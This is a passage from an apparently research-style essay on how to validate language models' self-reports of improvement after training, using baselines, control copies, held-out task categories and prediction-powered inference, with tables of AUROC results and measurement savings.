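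Other models can also provide a baseline without seeing anything from the model being tested. The experimenter could ask several of them how much a typical model gains from this kind of training and average their answers. If a model's own report is no more accurate than this average, it probably reflects general knowledge about training. The average will do well if every version in the series improves by about the same amount, which is another reason to include versions that got worse and unchanged copies.

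In another experiment, Hathidara tested an agent's trained forecasts on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. A formula that used even simpler cues, only the step number and the length of the output, did better than the agent in two of them.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's confidence | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
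| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of both cues | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The last row shows that the forecasts contained information beyond these cues, even where the formula did better. For reports of improvement, the equivalent cues might be the number of edits, the length of the new answers or the time since the last update. An experimenter could fit a formula to these cues and check what information the self-report adds.

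On ordinary tasks, confidence and accuracy often rise together, so a report based on either would look the same. The series should therefore also include versions in which the two moved differently. For example, Sumit and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, which made it more confident but not more accurate. If such a version reports an improvement, it may be basing the report on its confidence. A version that became more accurate but less confident would be just as informative, as would questions on which training made a model more consistent in a false belief.

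Training a model to report on itself can change the abilities it reports on, so the experimenter has to measure them again after training. Even then, the model's self-reports can become more accurate without better self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B on records of its own behaviour, and the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on a test of demographic bias rose by 0.22. But the correlation between Llama's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, which involves no self-report, also rose by 0.13. The training had made Llama more typical and therefore easier to predict, so only about 0.09 of the gain seems to reflect better self-knowledge.

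### Training on questions with known answers

If a model's reports fail these tests, a developer could train it to give better ones. Perez and Long propose training models on many kinds of questions about themselves with known answers, such as how accurate they are on a topic or whether they wrote a certain text. One group of questions asks how a model's capabilities would change with step-by-step reasoning or internet access, which is close to asking about improvement. Perez and Long would leave whole categories of questions out of training and test the model on those to see whether the training generalizes.

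They also suggest training a second copy of the model as a control. One copy learns to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", while the other learns to answer "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Both get similar practice with the subject and style, so a difference between them should come from training on questions about the model itself. To test reports of improvement, one copy could learn to report its own measured gains and the other the gains of a different model.

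Perez and Long hoped that this training would carry over from checkable questions to questions about consciousness, where nobody knows the right answers, but worried that it might create or alter the states they wanted to detect. Both problems are easier to handle when the reports are about improvement. A developer can measure the model's performance again after the training to see whether it changed, and can score the model's reports on every category left out of the training. For example, a developer could train a model to report gains in arithmetic and chemistry, then test whether its reports also track gains in translation.

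### Is a validated report still useful?

One objection to validating a report of improvement is that you have to measure the improvement to do it, and then you no longer need the report. This objection seems right where a good test exists and is easy to run. A developer who can run 2,000 questions overnight has no reason to ask the model how it did.

Reports of improvement could be useful for tasks that are hard to measure. Judging whether a model has become better at planning a month-long research project, for example, might take many expert hours for each attempt. If the model's reports had tracked measured gains on many easier-to-grade tasks, they might give some evidence about this one too. This would work only if the reports stayed accurate on new kinds of tasks. A developer would have to demonstrate that by testing them on whole kinds of tasks that had been held out, including some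 that are long and hard to grade, because accuracy on new arithmetic questions would be little evidence of accuracy on research projects.

Evidence for such transfer is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found some transfer between different kinds of questions about a model's own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found much less transfer from single replies to general tendencies. Training Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its next reply raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6% on categories it hadn't trained on, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Improvement concerns performance across many tasks, so it resembles a general tendency more than a property of one reply.

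A report can also reduce the amount of measurement needed without replacing it. In prediction-powered inference, a researcher collects easily obtained predictions for many cases and true results for a few, then uses the true results to correct the predictions. Here the prediction would be the change a model reports on each task. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of true results needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, where $R$ is the correlation between predictions and true results.

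| Correlation between reported and true change | Reduction in tasks to measure | Tasks still needed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

A weak report therefore saves almost no effort, but a strong one could save most of it when each result takes hours of expert work. The same formula applies to forecasts from an outside model, so a self-report is worth collecting only if it predicts better, takes fewer resources or adds information that the outside forecasts lack.

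A validation can also go out of date, because further training changes how a model reports on itself as well as its ability. The bias in its self-reports may change too. An outside judge that stays the same may be too generous, but its bias is constant and cancels when its scores from before and after training are compared. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues found that their model's ability to check its own judgements declined late in training. A developer who relies on self-reports would therefore have to keep measuring a random sample of the costly tasks for each new version.
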